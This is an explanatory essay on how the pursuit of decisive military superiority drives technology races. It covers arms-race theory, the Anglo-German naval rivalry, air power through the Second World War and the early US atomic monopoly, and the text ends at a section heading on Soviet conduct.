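# How the pursuit of decisive military superiority has driven technology races, from aviation to artificial intelligence

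## What is decisive military superiority, and why does seeking it start a race?

Decisive military superiority is an advantage in armed force so large that a rival cannot win a war or hold out against the threat of one. States have always sought it through bigger armies and fleets. Since the Industrial Revolution they have also sought it through new technologies, including ironclad warships, bombers, the atomic bomb, missiles, satellites, precision-guided weapons and now artificial intelligence. They keep spending on it because they hope to get too far ahead for a rival to catch up, and because they fear the rival will do so first.

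Decisive military superiority falls between two related concepts, overmatch and decisive strategic advantage. Overmatch is the US military's word for capabilities that a rival's forces cannot effectively counter. It usually describes a fight, such as one between a missile battery and an enemy whose own missiles have a shorter range. An army can have overmatch in every engagement and still not get what its government wanted from the war. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead great enough to allow complete world domination, and had in mind whoever first builds AI far more capable than people across nearly all fields. A state has decisive military superiority over a particular rival, and may have it only for a while.

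In *Arms Races* (1958), the American political scientist Samuel Huntington defined an arms race as a peacetime build-up in which two states or coalitions add to their weapons in response to each other, because of conflicting aims or mutual fear. He does not count the US Navy's growth in the 1880s and 1890s as an arms race because it was apparently not a response to any other navy. A technology race is a broader concept that covers any competition to be first with a new kind of capability, military or not.

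Such races are fairly recent. A sailing warship of 1850 differed little from one of 1650. Shipyards could finish a vessel in a few months and navies then used it for most of a century, so an admiral could rarely expect to gain an advantage from invention. Industrialization changed this, and it also made wars more total and defeat more final. According to Huntington, this made superiority appealing in peacetime, because a state with enough of it might gain the benefits of a war without the risks of fighting.

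### Superiority and parity

Suppose two states each want only to match the other. If one has 100 units of force, such as ships, divisions or warheads, and the other builds up to 100, both have what they want and can stop.

Now suppose that each state wants 1.2 times the other's force. If one has 100, the rival builds 120. The first then builds up to 144, the rival to 173, and the first to 207. No pair of numbers satisfies both sides, so the race continues until budgets stop it. If neither state can afford more than 200, both finish at 200, as evenly matched as two states seeking parity would have been at 100, but at twice the cost. If one can afford 300, it stops at 240 with its margin intact, and the poorer state stays behind.

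Two rivals can both get the military strength they want, relative to each other, only if the ratios they seek multiply to one or less. By 1912 Britain was holding to 16 capital ships for every 10 German ones, and Admiral Tirpitz, the architect of the German fleet, had come to accept it. Britain's ratio of 1.6 times Germany's 0.625 is exactly 1, so the two aims were compatible, and that naval race did slacken. At the London naval conference of 1930, the United States wanted to hold Japan to 60 percent of American strength in heavy cruisers, while Japan wanted 70 percent. Although Japan was asking for less than equality, the aims were incompatible, since the United States wanted 1.67 times Japan's strength, and 1.67 times 0.7 is about 1.17. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis quotes the Japanese spokesman, who explained that holding Japan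 to 60 percent rather than 70 would make an American attack possible.

Bad information can start a race just as ambition can. Huntington notes that in 1914 the Germans estimated that the French army had 121,000 more men than their own, while the French estimated that the German army had 134,000 more than theirs. If two states want only parity but overestimate each other's forces like this, they will race as if both wanted superiority.

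States that are already ahead seldom start these races. Huntington estimated that in nine races out of ten, the challenger's slogan was parity or superiority, and the challenger was usually the weaker side. Increasing a lead from 2:1 to 3:1 rarely adds enough safety to justify the expense and the hostility it creates.

### Fear without ambition

The arithmetic does not explain why a state that does not want to dominate anyone would want 1.2 times its rival's force. John Herz gave the classic explanation in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). When groups live side by side with no authority above them, each must worry that the others will attack. Each gathers power to escape the power of the others, which makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst too. Herz was writing under the threat of atomic war, but he thought the dilemma was about as old as human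 society.

Jervis developed the idea by comparing states with householders, who can put bars on their windows without threatening their neighbors. States can rarely protect themselves so harmlessly. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy strong enough to do that could also cut Germany off from its trade and colonies. Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct, because it overlooked the threat that the Royal Navy already posed to German trade and colonies.

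He also reproduces a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage, and if only Russia did, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a lot of money for no gain. The memorandum still recommended building, because that outcome was better than letting Russia build alone, but it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

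How hard this trap is to escape depends on what each side most wants. In the game theory model called the Stag Hunt, every player most wants mutual restraint and arms only out of fear that another will. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player would do best by arming while the other stays disarmed, and in a single round arming is the only rational move. A technology that promises decisive superiority pushes states from the Stag Hunt towards the Prisoner's Dilemma, because having it alone starts to look better than nobody having it.

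Weapons also matter, and Jervis identifies two relevant properties. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. In budgets, defence has the advantage if a state can offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack by spending less than a dollar on defence. If fifty cents is enough, the state can offset a rival's extra $100 with $50, the rival may then add $25, and the increases shrink until they stop. In a crisis, attack has the advantage if striking is better than waiting, given the forces both sides already have.

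The second variable is whether observers can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. A line of forts can't be used to invade another country, but tanks can be used either to invade or to cut off an invader. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga thought the distinction hopeless, because whether a weapon looked offensive or defensive depended on which end of it one was looking at. Jervis thinks the distinction holds often enough to be useful, and he combines the two variables into four possible worlds.

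| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | The worst case. Arms races are likely, and a crisis gives both sides reason to strike first. | The dilemma operates, but less strongly. States may find levels of arms that suit them both. |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | States can arm without menacing others, but aggression may pay. A build-up for attack gives warning. | The safest case. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive forces. |

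Europe before 1914 came close to the worst case because governments misjudged their own weapons. Trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage once the fighting started, and Jervis argues that governments would have been in the safest case had they understood this. Instead, they expected attack to succeed because they remembered Bismarck's quick victories. Anyone judging a new military technology in peacetime could make a similar mistake, because no one has fought with it yet and there are only beliefs to go on.

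Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, disputes that the dilemma comes and goes in this way, arguing that great powers are always under it and that it almost invariably makes them compete. The 1920s are a problem for that view, because Britain and France expected the defence to dominate and armed lightly. But they don't clearly support the opposing view either, since the 1930s ended in war. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* raises a different challenge with a formal model in which states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. States are best off when defence is very strong, but as attack gets easier their welfare falls and then partly recovers, so they are worst off somewhere in the middle. If the model is right, making attack slightly harder could leave states worse off.

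### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist, turned the action and reaction of arming into mathematics in 1919. Let x and y be the armaments of two states. In the simplest version, where both react in the same way:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = kx − ay + g

The left-hand side is the rate at which a state's arms grow. The term ky represents fear, which speeds that growth in proportion to the rival's arms. The term ax represents the burden of the state's own arms, which slows growth as its people become more reluctant to pay. The term g represents grievance, which would lead the state to arm even if the rival had no arms.

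The race stops when neither side's arms are changing. If both sides have equal arms, this happens at a level of g/(a − k), where g is grievance, a is drag and k is fear. With g = 20 and a = 1, that level is 100 when k is 0.8, 200 when k is 0.9 and 400 when k is 0.95. Once k reaches 1, no such level exists. At exactly 1, fear and drag cancel and grievance adds 20 units per period indefinitely, while above 1 the growth accelerates.

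So a modest rise in fear can double the armaments on both sides with no change in anyone's grievances, and a slightly larger one can remove the stopping point altogether. When a = 1, k is the multiple of the rival's force that fear alone leads a state to seek. Superiority-seekers at 1.2 are therefore past the threshold, while parity-seekers are exactly at it, and their race can stop only if neither has a grievance. The dollar test is in effect also a test of k, since cheap defence lets a state answer its rival with less than it faces.

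Jervis thinks the theory fits the years before 1914 well, because governments then adjusted their defence budgets sharply in response to each other's. But James Fearon points out in *Arming and Arms Races* (2011) that Richardson's equations leave out governments' decisions. Arms increase because of the coefficients, and neither government has the option of using its weapons.

Fearon's own model puts the decisions back. Two equal states choose, period after period, whether to build one more unit and then whether to attack, and an attack succeeds if the attacker has at least m times the defender's arms. Provided that the states are patient enough and conquest is worth enough to them, both build until neither could win by adding one unit while the other added none. In symbols, they stop at the first whole number a for which a + 1 is less than ma, which is the first whole number above 1/(m −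 1). If an attacker needs three times the defender's force, one unit each will do. If it needs twice, they stop at two units, and if it needs only 1.2 times, at six. At m = 1 they never stop. (This 1.2 is the ratio that an attacker needs in order to win. It should not be confused with the ratio that a state would like to have.)

In a fuller version of the model, the two states may also go to war at the outset to avoid the cost of the race. This happens when attacking is easy enough and building up enough arms to be safe would take long enough.

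### Races in numbers and races in kind

Both models are based on the number of units of a single weapon. A new weapon can make that number irrelevant, so Huntington distinguished races in numbers from races in kind, in which states compete to develop new weapons. No one knows in advance how long a race in numbers will last. Resources and determination decide it, and a state that falls well behind is unlikely to catch up. In a race in kind, each new weapon restarts the competition and gives whoever was behind another chance, so the rivals tend towards equality whatever ratio either was aiming at.

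The British battleship *Dreadnought* shows how a new type of weapon can shrink a leader's advantage. The Royal Navy's traditional rule was never to introduce anything that made its existing fleet obsolete, and to quickly outbuild anyone else who did. In 1904 Sir John Fisher proposed to break the rule with a battleship carrying only big guns. In the older types Britain had 63 battleships to Germany's 26, a lead of about 2.4 to 1. By 1908 Britain had authorized twelve of the new type and Germany nine, a lead of 1.3 to 1, and many Germans were delighted. Fisher argued that the Americans and the Germans were already close to the same design, so Britain's old lead would lose its value anyway. Events supported him, and the German fleet never exceeded 64 percent of British strength in the new class. Huntington saw the same logic in the American decision to build the hydrogen bomb, and concluded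 that "what is technically possible tends to become politically necessary."

He scorned the idea, though, that a breakthrough would bring lasting superiority. Separate laboratories working on the same problem tend to solve it at about the same time, and turning a design into a usable stock of weapons takes years, which gives the runner-up time to start. He thought the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 was a special case, because the weapon was left over from one war when a different rivalry began. If he was right, most states that seek decisive superiority through invention could not keep it even if they achieved it. But his evidence was thin for such a confident claim, since seven of the thirteen races he listed were naval and only one was nuclear.

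He was equally wary of states that claim to want an absolute capability, meaning a defence or weapon so good that the rival's efforts stop mattering. He thought this claim usually hides a wish for superiority, and that states sometimes deceive themselves with it. Germany's rulers believed that their Army Law of 1893 had given them an army no other power could surpass. They stopped building it up and concentrated on the navy, then discovered in 1911 that France and Russia together had overtaken them on land.

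### When racing is the sensible choice

Charles Glaser argues in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (2004) that joining an arms race can be rational. If a build-up is the best available way for a state to protect itself in its circumstances, then arming is the right policy even if it provokes a war, because the alternatives were worse. The races to worry about are those a state enters when its situation does not call for them, since they make war more likely for no good reason.

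His theory therefore has to distinguish the two situations. An account of it in GW Research (2012), a George Washington University magazine, starts with relative power: the richer state is more likely to win a race, and the war after it. But relative power is not enough to go on, because some states are easy to defend. Distance makes defense easier, especially across water, and so do nuclear weapons, which let a much poorer state deter a stronger one. A secure state has little to gain from racing. Racing can make sense when attack has the advantage, when a declining state faces a rising one, or when new technology is about to make the weapons in which a state leads worthless, which was Fisher's predicament in 1904.

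The right response to a rival also depends on its motives. Glaser argues in *Fear Factor* (2024) that the standard prescription for dealing with a greedy state is deterrence, through more military strength and a clear show of resolve. The answer is harder when the rival is merely insecure, because the same measures make it more insecure.

This reasoning is more persuasive as a way of judging races afterwards than as advice to a government in the middle of one. The government has to guess which side a largely untried weapon will favour, whether its own power is really slipping, and whether its rival is greedy or frightened. Most European decision makers in 1914 were mistakenly sure that attack had the advantage, so they would have judged that they met the first of the conditions.

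### Four tests

Four questions can help judge whether a particular race was worth running. Did one state have a working capability first, not just a prototype or an announcement? Did its lead last, counting from that moment until the rival had an equivalent? Did the lead decide anything, either by winning a war or through compellence, which means using a threat to make a rival do or undo something (deterrence only has to stop it from acting)? And was the leader safer afterwards? The last question is the hardest to answer because it requires a comparison with a world in which the race never happened. A state can also meet the first three conditions and still be no safer, if its success frightened other states into arming.

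The ironclad race between France and Britain is a convenient test case because it is long over. France had fewer ships and bet on new ones. It launched its first ironclad in November 1859, thirteen months before Britain. In May 1861 France had fifteen built or building to Britain's seven. In February 1863 each side had four ready for action, but the French ships carried 146 guns to Britain's 116. France stayed level or ahead until 1865, but by 1866 Britain had nineteen ironclads to France's thirteen, with heavier guns. France never fought Britain during the years it was level or ahead, and Huntington cites a British military historian's remark that hardly anyone in either country remembers that command of the sea had changed hands. Afterwards the two navies returned to three British ships for every two French, the ratio France had set out to overturn in 1841.

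## Why did states race for air power, and did it decide wars?

Orville and Wilbur Wright made the first powered aeroplane flight in 1903, and within a few years people in Britain were worrying about aircraft in war. Britain relied on the sea and the Royal Navy to keep invaders out, and aircraft could fly over both. Historians often illustrate the alarm with a story about Lord Northcliffe, the owner of the *Daily Mail*. In November 1906 his paper reported that the Brazilian airman Alberto Santos-Dumont had flown 722 feet, and Northcliffe supposedly telephoned his editor to say that the real news was that "England is no longer an island". He may never have made the call. *No longer an island? — III*, a post on the aviation history blog Airminded, traces the story to two biographies from the late 1950s that cite no source. Northcliffe's secretary linked the remark instead to Louis Blériot's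 flight across the Channel in 1909.

Early flights clearly alarmed Britain. In 1908 a German airship, Count Zeppelin's LZ-4, flew more than 240 miles in twelve hours. The British aviation expert Baden Baden-Powell then warned that the fleet would no longer be the country's first line of defence in wartime, according to Airminded's *Herr Martin's modest proposal*. After Blériot flew across the Channel, The Spectator (1909) wrote that Britain had already lost the potential advantages of being an island. In 1909, and again in early 1913, people around Britain reported airships that were not there. One evening in February 1913, coastguards at Hornsea in Yorkshire watched a bright light travel west, according to a report reproduced in Airminded's *Post-blogging the 1913 scareships*.

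### The Hague ban and the first spending

Governments had already tried to limit bombing at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, where they agreed not to drop explosives from balloons, or by similar new methods, for five years. The Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026) attributes the short term to an American delegate, Captain Crozier. He argued that balloons were so inaccurate that their bombs would hit bystanders without helping the side that dropped them, but he expected the technology to improve, so he proposed a ban that would expire.

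The ban on dropping explosives from balloons expired in September 1905. By the second Hague conference, in 1907, engineers had built airships that could steer. France, which led the world in aviation, opposed renewing the ban and did not sign. Neither did Germany or Russia, which were building up their own air fleets. According to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907*, Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify it. They had almost no military aircraft to give up. France instead proposed a rule against bombarding undefended towns "by any means whatsoever", which did not protect defended towns. The renewed ban also stopped applying once a state that had not joined it entered the war, so it did not apply in either world war.

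In December 1912 the U.S. Naval Institute published a comparison of national spending on aviation, including public donations. France spent the most, at $7.4 million, followed by Russia with $5 million, Germany with $2.25 million, and Britain and Italy with $2.1 million each. France expected to have about 350 aeroplanes by the end of the year and wanted 1,000, while Germany had thirty airships to France's eight. By December 1913 German donors had overtaken French ones, raising £361,725 for their national flying fund against £245,316 for the French fund, according to The Spectator (1914). The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission notes that the countries that felt most vulnerable tried hardest, which suggests that fear was at least as strong a motive as ambition.

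Soldiers expected less of aircraft than newspapers did. *A New Sphere*, a chapter in the book *War and Technology*, recounts that the British general Ian Hamilton doubted in 1909 that aircraft could carry enough explosive or aim it well, and that Ferdinand Foch, later the Allied supreme commander, thought in 1910 that air power would be peripheral. Italy's war against Turkey in Libya supported Hamilton's doubts. Italian airmen dropped the first bombs from aeroplanes there in 1911, but they stopped because they missed too often and could carry too little, though airships did better. Before 1914, armies bought aircraft mostly for reconnaissance.

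The United States came last in the 1912 comparison, with $140,000. The article called for a national aerodynamics laboratory and pointed to the one Germany had founded at Göttingen. In March 1915 Congress took a small step in that direction by creating the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) in two short paragraphs of a naval spending act. The committee had twelve unpaid members and $5,000 a year for five years (Defense Media Network). In 1917 it began building its own laboratory in Virginia, where its engineers later designed drag-reducing engine cowlings and tested wing shapes that any manufacturer could use. NASA, which absorbed the committee in 1958, says their combined research has found uses in nearly all civil, commercial and military aircraft (NASA, 2005). NASA made this claim while celebrating an anniversary, but it is plausible because lower drag benefits an airliner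 as much as a bomber.

### Fighters over the Western Front

Scouting aircraft may have made their biggest difference in the first weeks of the First World War. In September 1914 they helped the Allies discover that the German army nearing Paris had changed direction. The turn exposed its flank and opened a gap between two German armies, and the French counterattacked at the Marne. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Influence of Airpower on the Marne* suggests that these few fragile machines influenced the war more than the thousands of better ones flying in 1918. The 1914-1918-online encyclopedia's *Air Warfare* more cautiously calls the airmen's help at the Marne uneven. Either way, each side now had a reason to shoot down the other's scouts.

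A pilot aims best by pointing the whole aircraft at his target, but a machine gun firing straight ahead would hit his own propeller. In 1915 the Dutch designer Anthony Fokker gave the Germans a synchronizing gear, which let the gun fire only when no blade was in front of it. His single-winged fighter, the Eindecker, reached the front in the middle of that year and sharply increased British losses. At Verdun in early 1916 the Germans massed 168 fighters to protect their observers.

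The French answered with a new fighter, the Nieuport 11, and new tactics. Their fighters stopped flying close to the observation aircraft and began flying in groups to hunt German planes. They slowly won back control of the air over Verdun, and the British copied their tactics when they took the offensive over the Somme that summer.

Germany regained the advantage in the winter of 1916–17 with its Albatros fighters. In April 1917, during the Battle of Arras, well-trained German pilots shot down so many British aircraft that the month became known as "Bloody April". The losses forced the British to rethink their training. From mid-1917 the Allies were ahead again as they brought in more and better aircraft, such as the S.E.5a and the Sopwith Camel. British fighters also had a new synchronizing gear that sent pulses through a column of fluid. The Germans recovered examples from crashed aircraft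 but mistook the device for ordinary hydraulics and could not make it work.

Until then this was what Huntington called a race in kind, in which each new fighter gave the side that was behind another chance. It ended more like a race in numbers. The British air services grew from 1,244 people in August 1914 to 291,748 in October 1918. Germany could not match Allied industry, so it concentrated its aircraft at particular places and times. Control of the air helped the Allied armies win in 1918, because it let their airmen direct artillery and attack supply lines and made it harder for German airmen to do the same. But 1914-1918-online cites the historian John Morrow's judgement that air power did not decide the war.

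### The theory of the bomber

On 13 June 1917 fourteen German Gotha bombers attacked London in daylight and killed 162 people, including 16 children at a school. German commanders hoped such raids would win the war, possibly because of intelligence reports that Britain was close to rebellion. But Londoners were furious and wanted Germany bombed in return. The government asked General Jan Smuts to investigate. He recommended a separate air force and suggested that bombing might one day become the main way of waging war. Britain formed the Royal Air Force (RAF) in 1918.

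The 1917 raids also produced evidence that defenders could stop bombers. Britain based high-altitude fighters at airfields with telephone links to observers, and the Gothas suffered such heavy losses that Germany abandoned daylight raids. Even so, much of the thinking about air power over the next twenty years assumed that bombers would always get through.

The Italian general Giulio Douhet made the fullest case that air power could decide wars in *The Command of the Air* (1921). He argued that trenches had made it nearly impossible for armies to break through, but aircraft could fly over them. He thought the sky was too big to guard, so money spent on fighters and anti-aircraft guns was wasted. Instead, he said, a state should build bombers, strike first at the enemy's airfields and aircraft factories, and then attack cities with explosives, fire and gas until the people forced their government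 to make peace. The army and navy would only need to hold out until then.

Hugh Trenchard, who had commanded British airmen in France and led the RAF through the 1920s, also thought bombing mattered mainly for its effect on morale. He put this at twenty times the material effect, though no one had measured it. In the United States, Brigadier General Billy Mitchell told a presidential inquiry in 1925 that American aircraft could attack Japan from Alaska. These men had very little experience of bombing to go on, and the RAF had a motive to believe in strategic bombing because it used it to justify its existence when budgets were tight.

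If Douhet was right, air power belonged in the worst of Jervis's four worlds. Attack had the advantage, whoever struck first would gain most, and offensive forces were hard to tell from defensive or even civilian ones. Delegates to the World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in February 1932, discussed abolishing bombers. But a country could turn its airliners into bombers, so a ban seemed to require international control of civil aviation too, and governments could not agree on that. Britain also wanted to keep bombing for "police purposes" in outlying regions, because the RAF was using aircraft to control Iraq and other parts of the empire. The British politician Stanley Baldwin said during the talks, in November 1932, that "the bomber will always get through". Germany walked out in October 1933, and the talks ended without agreement in 1934. *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament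 Policy*, on 1914-1918-online, notes that the whole League of Nations effort to reduce arms, which ran from 1926 to 1935, also failed.

Baldwin's claim made sense as long as defenders could not find the bombers. A country that does not know where a raid is coming from has to keep fighters in the air everywhere, and most will be in the wrong place. By 1940 Britain had a chain of radar stations that could detect aircraft while they were still over the sea. Observers on the ground followed the raiders inland, and both sent their reports by telephone to operations rooms. Controllers there plotted each raid on a map and guided fighters towards it by radio. The fighters could therefore wait on the ground, saving fuel and pilots, until there was a raid to attack. The system worked like the telephone network of 1917, but radar detected raids from much farther away, and Hurricanes and Spitfires were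 fast enough to use the warning.

Germany failed to win control of the air by day and turned to bombing cities at night. Baldwin was still partly right, because fighters at first could rarely find the bombers in the dark. But the night raids killed far fewer people than British planners had feared, and Britain did not ask for peace.

### The bombing of Germany

The Allies' own bombing campaign was a much bigger test. The United States set up the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945) to study the results, with positions for 300 civilians, 350 officers and 500 enlisted men. Its teams followed the armies into Germany to reach records before they disappeared. They inspected several hundred plants, cities and areas, and interviewed thousands of Germans, including nearly all the surviving leaders. They also compared production records with the dates of raids. They could not visit targets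 in Soviet-held territory.

German arms production tripled after Albert Speer became armaments minister in early 1942, even as the bombing increased. According to the Survey's figures, weapons factories fared differently from the industries that supplied them.

| | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| **Aircraft deliveries to the German air force, per year** | 15,596 (1942) | 39,807 (1944) |
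| **Tanks and other armoured vehicles, per month** | 1,616 (August 1944) | 1,854 (December 1944) |
| **Output of the synthetic oil plants, tons per month** | 316,000 (before the attacks of May 1944) | 17,000 (September 1944) |
| **Aviation fuel from synthetic plants, tons per month** | 175,000 (April 1944) | 5,000 (September 1944) |
| **Railway freight cars loaded, per week** | about 900,000 (mid-August 1944) | 214,000 (early March 1945) |

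Germany could raise arms output because it had started with so much unused capacity. It had planned for short wars, many of its factories worked a single shift, and it had plenty of spare machinery. Bombs also wrecked buildings more easily than the machine tools inside them. The RAF's attacks on cities before autumn 1944 had little effect on war production, because most factories stood on the edges of cities and output largely recovered within weeks. Morale fell, and the Survey thought that Germans would have voted to leave the war well before the end, but they lived in a police state and most kept going to work.

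American commanders preferred to attack particular industries by day, believing that heavily armed bombers flying in formation could defend themselves. The raids on Schweinfurt, which made about half of Germany's ball bearings, proved them wrong. On 17 August 1943 the Americans lost 36 of 200 bombers there, and on 14 October they lost 62 of 228 and another 138 were damaged. They did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months, while the Germans repaired and dispersed the plants, drew on stocks and redesigned equipment to use other bearings. The Survey found no evidence that the raids had any measurable effect on essential war production.

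The P-51 Mustang, a fighter with the range to escort bombers deep into Germany, changed the campaign when it arrived in December 1943. Commanders soon ordered the escorts to seek out German fighters instead of just guarding the bombers. American airmen claimed to have destroyed more than 1,100 German fighters in each of the first three months of 1944, and Germany lost experienced pilots it could not replace. German air generals said they had only 80 operational aircraft to oppose the Normandy landings in June. Raids on aircraft factories thus did more damage by drawing German fighters into battle than by destroying the factories.

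Once the German air force could no longer stop them, bombers could return to the same target as often as necessary. They had to do this at the Leuna oil plant, where several thousand workers had production partly running again about ten days after the first attack, on 12 May 1944. The Allies bombed it again on 28 May, and it restarted on 3 June. It took 22 attacks and 18,328 tons of bombs to hold Leuna to an average of 9 percent of capacity until the end of the war. Early in 1945 the Germans massed 1,200 tanks on the Vistula to stop the Soviet army, but the tanks had no fuel and the Soviets overran them. The attack on railways and canals did even wider damage, because German industry ran on coal that could no longer reach it.

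The Survey concluded that Allied air power was decisive in Western Europe. It also acknowledged that the full effects of Germany's economic collapse had not reached the German front lines when Allied armies overran them. The loss of territory also contributed to the collapse. Soviet troops took the Romanian oilfields in August 1944, and lost territory accounted for almost a third of the fall in steel output in the second half of that year.

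### More than output

Germany's rising weapons output, which critics of the bombing often cite, is an incomplete measure of the raids' effect. It doesn't account for how many more weapons Germany would have made without the raids. It also counts weapons as they left the factory, and many never reached a battle. Fighter deliveries peaked at 3,375 in September 1944, but the Survey could not establish what happened to most of these aircraft. It suggested that some were lost on the way to their bases or on the ground, and that others lacked fuel or pilots. Repairing and dispersing the oil plants alone took up to 350,000 workers.

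Venable and Lukasik (2021), in *'Bombing to Win' at 25*, point to two historians who have strengthened this case. Phillips O'Brien argues that air and sea power let the Allies prevent German weapons from being built and destroy others on their way to the front, as well as in battle. Adam Tooze finds that the attacks on transport and the economy after September 1944 had devastating and immediate effects. But Britain put 40 to 50 percent of its war production into its air forces and the United States 35 percent, and together they lost more than 158,000 airmen. Showing that the bombing campaign was the best use of those resources would require knowing what the same steel, fuel and crews could have done elsewhere.

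In *Bombing to Win*, Pape (1996) examined more than thirty air campaigns and concluded that bombing can make a government give in when it attacks the enemy's military strategy, but not when it attacks the economy, the population or the leaders. He distinguishes four approaches. Punishment hurts civilians so that they will press their government to stop fighting. Risk does the same in gradual steps, leaving time to concede. Decapitation targets leaders and their communications. Denial, the approach he favours, targets the forces and supplies the enemy needs to carry out its plan, so that fighting on looks pointless.

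Pape counts a campaign as a success only if the enemy gives in long before complete military defeat. By that standard the bombing of Germany failed, because Allied armies had to fight all the way to Berlin. The Strategic Bombing Survey could call the same campaign decisive because it judged whether air power had helped to win. Mendes (2019), in *Air Power Meets Clausewitz*, questions Pape's underlying premise that coercion is fundamentally different from war.

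Other critics, whom Venable and Lukasik review, dispute the findings. John Warden, a retired air force colonel, thought Pape undervalued attacks on leadership, and Barry Watts thought he gave too little weight to chance and friction. Daniel Byman and Matthew Waxman used NATO's 1999 air war against Serbia to argue that bombing can add to other kinds of pressure. In that war, attacks on Serbian forces in Kosovo did little to stop ethnic cleansing, and Slobodan Milosevic moved towards a settlement only after NATO turned to targets deep inside Serbia. This counts against Pape's preference for denial, but it doesn't prove that strategic bombing decided the outcome, because Milosevic was also under diplomatic and economic pressure.

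### A jet too late

Germany won the race to develop jets, and its Me 262 was among the most modern aircraft in general operation at the end of the war. According to the Survey, production started late because the German air force was slow to see the value of jets, and Hitler delayed it further in 1944 by ordering the Me 262 converted into a fighter-bomber. Germany had built 1,400 jets by May 1945, when it was short of fuel and good pilots. The Survey judged that the same jets six months earlier, with good pilots, would have sharply raised Allied losses but might still not have changed the course of the war.

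### First, ahead, decisive and safer

States often gained a lead in the air, but they rarely kept it for long. The Fokker's advantage lasted less than a year, and Germany's lead in jets ended with its defeat. By contrast, the Allied lead over the German air force from spring 1944 rested on production, fuel and trained pilots more than on any one invention, and Allied attacks on oil supplies stopped Germany from recovering.

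Japan came close to turning an air lead into a quick victory. In December 1941 it lost only 29 pilots in the attack on Pearl Harbor, and two days later its bombers sank the British warships *Prince of Wales* and *Repulse* off Malaya while losing four aircraft. After destroying the Allied air forces in the region, it conquered the Philippines, Malaya and the Dutch East Indies with fewer than 15,000 of its soldiers killed. Its planners expected that the United States would need 18 months to two years to go on the offensive and would eventually accept a compromise. But Japan had not prepared to replace aircraft and pilots on the scale of a long war, and it could not reach American factories, so the air lead that had decided this campaign lost its value as the war went on.

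Bombing had a much poorer record of compelling enemies to give in. It perhaps came closest in May 1940, when the Dutch army surrendered after Germany bombed Rotterdam and threatened to bomb Utrecht, but German ground forces were already deep in the country by then.

Britain would have been safer if no one had built bombers, because aircraft took away much of the protection of the Channel. But it could not stop Germany from building them, and without its own fighters and radar it would have been in far greater danger in 1940. The British army had reasoned in the same way about the Seistan railway in 1903. Germany had built its air force to help win short wars, but by 1945 Allied bombing had killed about 305,000 people there and left 7.5 million homeless.

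## What did the American atomic monopoly achieve?

Despite Allied bombing, Germany surrendered only after ground troops had overrun it. Japan surrendered in August 1945 without an invasion of its home islands, days after the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with one atomic bomb each. The United States had begun work on the bomb because it feared that Germany would build one first, but Germany surrendered before the bomb was ready. Until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949, only the United States had a weapon that many people thought no rival could resist.

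Historians still argue about how much the bomb contributed to Japan's surrender. The Soviet Union declared war on 8 August, two days after Hiroshima, which ended Japan's hope that Moscow would help it negotiate better terms. Emperor Hirohito spoke of a cruel new bomb in his broadcast to the nation, but his message to the armed forces two days later mentioned the Soviet attack and not the bomb. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) counts Japan as a success for nuclear compellence because Truman had warned that more bombs would follow Hiroshima, but it doesn't treat that threat as the only cause.

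### A small arsenal

In September 1945 American air planners asked for at least 123 atomic bombs, and preferably 466. At the end of the year the United States had two, according to figures the US Department of Energy released in the 1990s. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives a higher count for every year, but in both series the stockpile stayed tiny until 1948.

| Year | Bombs (Department of Energy) | Combined yield, kilotons (Department of Energy) | Bombs (Gartner) |
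|---|---|---|---|
| **1945** | 2 | 40 | 6 |
| **1946** | 9 | 180 | 11 |
| **1947** | 13 | 260 | 32 |
| **1948** | 50 | 1,250 | 110 |
| **1949** | 170 | 4,190 | 235 |
| **1950** | 299 | 9,530 | 369 |

The arsenal was even less usable than these numbers suggest. The early bombs weighed about five tons, and a team of some forty people needed about two days to assemble one. In mid-1948 the air force had only about thirty aircraft that could carry them. Officials also kept the figures on the arsenal so secret that the intelligence committee estimating how a Soviet offensive would unfold did not know how many atomic attacks to allow for.

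The first war plans were vague. Pincher, drafted in 1946, combined a blockade with an atomic air offensive from bases in Britain. Its planners knew too little about the Soviet Union to do much more than name the Moscow and Caucasus regions as the most important targets, according to *The Early War Plans* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

By 1949 the US war plan, Trojan, called for atomic attacks on 70 Soviet urban areas in about thirty days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, asked a committee with two officers from each service what this would achieve. In May 1949 Harmon, Rice and colleagues reported in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* that the attacks would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, though not permanently. They could kill as many as 2.7 million people, nearly nine times as many as Allied bombing had killed in Germany. But the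 attacks would not by themselves make the Soviet Union surrender, and they would make most Soviet people more willing to fight. They also would not seriously hamper the Soviet army's first advance into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. The army would weaken only later, as it ran out of fuel.

These estimates assumed that every bomb reached its target, because a separate study was examining the chances of delivery. The committee still wanted as many bombs as possible ready for early use, since nothing else could damage Soviet war industry so quickly. By its account, the bomb was a powerful weapon for a long war but might not save Western Europe from occupation in the meantime.

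### Soviet conduct under the monopoly

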